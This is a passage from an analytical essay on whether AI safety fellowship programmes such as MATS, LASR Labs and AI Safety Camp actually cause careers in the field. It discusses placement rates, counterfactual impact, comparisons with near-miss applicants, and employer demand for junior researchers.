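| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA fellows were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another fellowship afterwards. ERA seems to come earlier in people's careers, while MATS is more often the last programme before a job. Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another programme. But a second fellowship gives people another few months of paid training, and some may need six months to change career instead of three. Second fellowships also complicate the placement figures, because two programmes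 can each count the same person as a success.

The true amount of movement is probably higher. Some of the 647 were still on their fellowships and hadn't had a chance to do another, and people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

Clay found 13 direct moves between SPAR and MATS, counting both directions, which tied with the GovAI and ERA pair for the most. MATS had nine with AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, seven with ARENA and six with ERA. LASR Labs isn't in any of the ten pairs with the most moves, the lowest of which had four. Even if Clay recorded the programme whenever it appeared on a profile, eight to twelve of LASR Labs' roughly 80 alumni might have had to move to or from the same other programme for four moves to appear in the data.

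## Do job placements show that a programme works?

A placement rate counts the alumni who ended up in the field, including those who would have ended up there anyway. Evaluators use the term counterfactual impact for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme.

When a LASR participant gets a job at AISI, LASR Labs has added a researcher to the field only if the participant would not have got there without the programme and AISI would not have found someone equally good. If the participant was heading there anyway, the programme at most helped them get there sooner, and if AISI had an equally good candidate, the programme mainly changed who got the job.

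In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited public reporting on results by 17 talent programmes, including LASR Labs, MATS, SPAR, ERA and ARENA. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. None had fixed its measure of success before a cohort began. The programmes that discussed their counterfactual impact relied on asking participants about it.

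LASR Labs had given its 90% figure only in recruitment posts, and had no impact report. It doesn't seem to have replied to the audit or published a report since. ML4Good, which runs short training courses and wasn't among the 17, responded by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. It also said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

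Kidd, replying for MATS, said that Coefficient Giving had investigated the programme's impact in detail several times but hadn't published the results. The main funder may know much more than the public, but applicants and other donors can't check its work. A grantmaker choosing between proposals also doesn't necessarily measure what would have happened without the programme.

### What MATS alumni said in 2024

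MATS publishes more than most programmes, though its 2024 alumni survey is now old. The survey covered its first four programmes, up to the summer 2023 cohort, and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), in a job or internship or as independent researchers.

That is about 56 people out of roughly 157 alumni. The true share was between 36%, if none of the 85 or so who didn't reply worked in the field, and 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. If they were half as likely to work in the field as those who replied, the share was about 57%. MATS said at the time that it was looking up the rest, since most people's jobs are public, so this uncertainty is fairly easy to reduce.

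The answers about what MATS caused are harder to interpret. The share who said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS was also 78%, by coincidence. MATS combined the two answers, so readers can't tell how many chose "probably". The most common type of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong, which takes much less work than a conference paper. Ten per cent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. One respondent thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

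MATS also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor saw this as a warning, because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without the programme. MATS could then be reporting the effect of its selection as the effect of its training. That worry is reasonable, but people may also offer to work unpaid because they can't get the same mentoring elsewhere. LASR's entire 2023 cohort of 22 was unpaid, which does not by itself show that all of them would have entered the field without the programme.

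Kidd says MATS is working on a new impact analysis, which it doesn't seem to have published yet. MATS has posted newer data in an unsigned analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. Asked how the programme had helped, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The table puts skills first, but the accompanying text ranks them below connections and credentials, so these figures need some care. MATS treats the survey as an upper limit on its impact, since successful alumni are more likely to respond.

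### How a headline figure shrinks

BlueDot Impact's 2022 AI alignment course is a rare case where the organisers tried to work out which careers they had changed. They had 450 applicants, offered places to 342 and spent £440 per student. When the course began, 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety. By early 2024 the number was 123, according to an alumni survey and the organisers' own search of LinkedIn profiles and personal websites.

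Of the course's participants, 123 (36%) now worked in AI safety, including 18 who already did when the course started. The organisers reread the career plans in the other 105 people's applications and found that 85 had already wanted to work in the field. The remaining 20 had planned something else or had no plan, and the organisers credited the course with their change of direction. The course cost about £1,200 for each of the 123 people in the field, but about £7,500 for each of the 20.

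Even the figure of 20 is a matter of judgement. Public interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so some of the 20 might have changed their minds without the course. But some of the 85 might have given up without it, which would make 20 too low. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so its organisers can never know which later steps it caused. The 108 applicants who didn't get a place could have provided a comparison, but BlueDot didn't report what they went on to do.

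AI Safety Camp paid an outside group, Arb Research, $10,000 to make the assessment. Both of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, as the report disclosed. Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from three of the online camps and found that 48 had published something on AI or AI safety. Only 21 had first published on the subject after the camp, not counting the camp project itself. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

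Holton and Yagudin estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of the camp's participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. In their separate survey, 17 of 24 respondents (71%) worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. Judged by that figure, the camp would look roughly ten times as effective as the estimate suggests.

A low percentage can still be a good result. Holton had expected to find hardly anyone whose career the camp had changed, and was surprised by how many there were. The camp also looked cheap at $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, compared with about $80,000 to fund an independent researcher for a year.

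### Comparing participants with near-misses

Both assessments depended on someone's guess about what each participant would otherwise have done. Programmes score their applicants and reject most of them, so they could reduce the guesswork with records they already hold. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally able, so if those who got in do much better later, the programme probably made the difference. The full version of this method, called a regression discontinuity design, uses the scores of everyone near the cut-off to estimate how far outcomes jump there.

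MATS's data support the idea that rankings near the admissions cutoff are mostly noise. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, who are more alike than the whole applicant pool, so the scores may still separate strong applicants from weak ones, but they are unlikely to separate two applicants ranked a few places apart.

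The auditor suggested checking who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. An evaluator can look up both without a survey. Programmes would still need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their scores for this.

In an invented example, LASR Labs admits 16 people and 14 of them (88%) are working in AI safety 18 months later, which is close to the placement rate it advertises. Of the 16 applicants who narrowly missed admission, ten (63%) are also working in the field. The programme's estimated effect is the difference between the two rates, 25 percentage points, so most of the people it placed would have found work in the field anyway.

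With groups this small, luck could easily produce such a gap. The 95% range runs from about -4 to 54 points, which includes no effect. Eight cohorts with the same results would give 112 of 128 participants against 80 of 128 near-misses, and the range would narrow to about 15 to 35 points. LASR Labs has run about six cohorts since 2023, and perhaps four are old enough for an 18-month check. Pooling its data with other programmes would give an answer sooner, although the result would be less specific to LASR Labs.

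Medical researchers have tried a simpler comparison. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* (Jacob, Gacad and colleagues, 2020) used public records to compare 55 fellows of a US programme with 47 rejected applicants, whether or not those applicants had come close to getting in. The programme trained cancer researchers to study how proven treatments get into everyday use. After applying, 65% of fellows published on the subject, against 32% of the rejected applicants, but fellows had also been ahead before applying, by 36% to 15%. The fellows' odds of publishing after applying were 3.8 times those of the rejected applicants, or 2.9 times once the researchers adjusted for earlier publications and career stage. The programme still seems to have helped, though with only 102 people the range around the adjusted figure was wide, from 1.2 to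 7.5.

Comparing only applicants near the cut-off can change the answer much more. Across 14 research grant programmes in Europe and North America, 26% of applicants who won early-career funding later won another grant, against 15% of those who missed out. Among applicants close to the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the apparent benefit of an early grant arose because funders had picked stronger applicants.

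Some applicants who narrowly miss a place at LASR Labs presumably go to MATS or Pivotal instead. Comparing LASR Labs participants with these near-misses would therefore measure the programme against applicants' next-best choice. That suits a donor deciding between programmes, but it would understate the programmes' combined effect.

### Objections to the comparison

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS aims to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, and doesn't expect all of them to owe their careers to it. If powerful AI is only a few years away, bringing a good researcher in a year early could matter a great deal. An evaluator can test whether MATS speeds up entry by recording how long each person in the same two groups took to find a first job. A single check at 18 months could miss the effect, because the near-misses might have caught up by then.

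Programmes also save employers work by screening candidates. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and found that the strongest hiring signal was having worked with a candidate or hearing a trusted colleague recommend them. A fellowship provides both. This screening is useful, but it could make the near-miss comparison too favourable to programmes. If an equally able near-miss applicant loses a job only because they lack a reference, the gap in placements will look like talent the programme added, when it only saved the employer some time. Hiring managers could be more helpful than alumni in judging this, since they can estimate how much work it would have taken to find the same person themselves.

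An ML4Good staff member wrote that the organisation runs a cohort of about 15 mostly for the best three people, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. We can learn very little about those three by comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

That answer is only partly convincing. One alum wrote in MATS's 2024 survey that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, and a single case like that could outweigh dozens of ordinary placements. But respondents to Holton and Yagudin's survey also named Apollo among the projects that grew out of contacts made at AI Safety Camp. Both programmes may have been necessary, so new organisations can be double-counted, as placements can. A near-miss comparison can help a programme decide whether to admit 20 people or 25, but whether the programme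 should exist at all depends partly on its few best alumni, and detailed case histories are probably the best evidence about them.

Random admission would give the clearest results, and one reader of the audit suggested that MATS try it for a single round among its best applicants. Kidd objected that MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and are much scarcer than good applicants. A poor match would waste their time, and the results would take 6 to 18 months. Random admission would probably be less disruptive at LASR Labs, where people apply before they know who the supervisors are. Either programme could look up its past applicants without a lottery and without taking up mentors' time. The bigger risk with past data is that a programme runs the analysis privately and publishes it only if the result is flattering. Publishing the method first would help prevent this.

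### Do employers need more junior researchers?

Even a perfect near-miss comparison doesn't count the people who would have been hired if a programme's alumni hadn't been. In the invented example, 24 people found work in the field. If employers had only 24 jobs to fill, the programme changed who got them but didn't grow the field, despite the 25-point gap. Checking for this would require asking employers who their next choice was, and hardly anyone has. The careers charity 80,000 Hours came closest when it reported 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering.

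These programmes produce plenty of junior researchers. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. MATS Research found that employers mainly lack senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more, so organisations look for people who need very little supervision. Training another capable beginner therefore mostly adds to the number of people competing for the same jobs. MATS Research describes its findings as impressions from interviews, but they are more believable because MATS trains junior researchers and has no obvious interest in reporting that they are plentiful.

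A programme could still help by making people more independent, since they would then need less of a senior colleague's time. Employers said they particularly wanted people who can pick promising projects without constant guidance, a skill LASR's first week is meant to teach. But they said three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone is independent or just works well under close supervision. They also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. A high placement rate for people who finished in 2023 or 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to the prospects of someone starting in 2027.

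A placement rate counts every job equally, but some jobs are much harder to fill than others. Kairos and Constellation argue that the field has a greater shortage of generalists, who run programmes and organisations, than of researchers, though they made the argument while launching a residency for generalists. Grantmakers are scarce too. Julian Hazell, formerly of Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety. A LASR alum who joined Coefficient Giving may well have filled a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, while one who won a popular junior research post probably beat someone almost as good.
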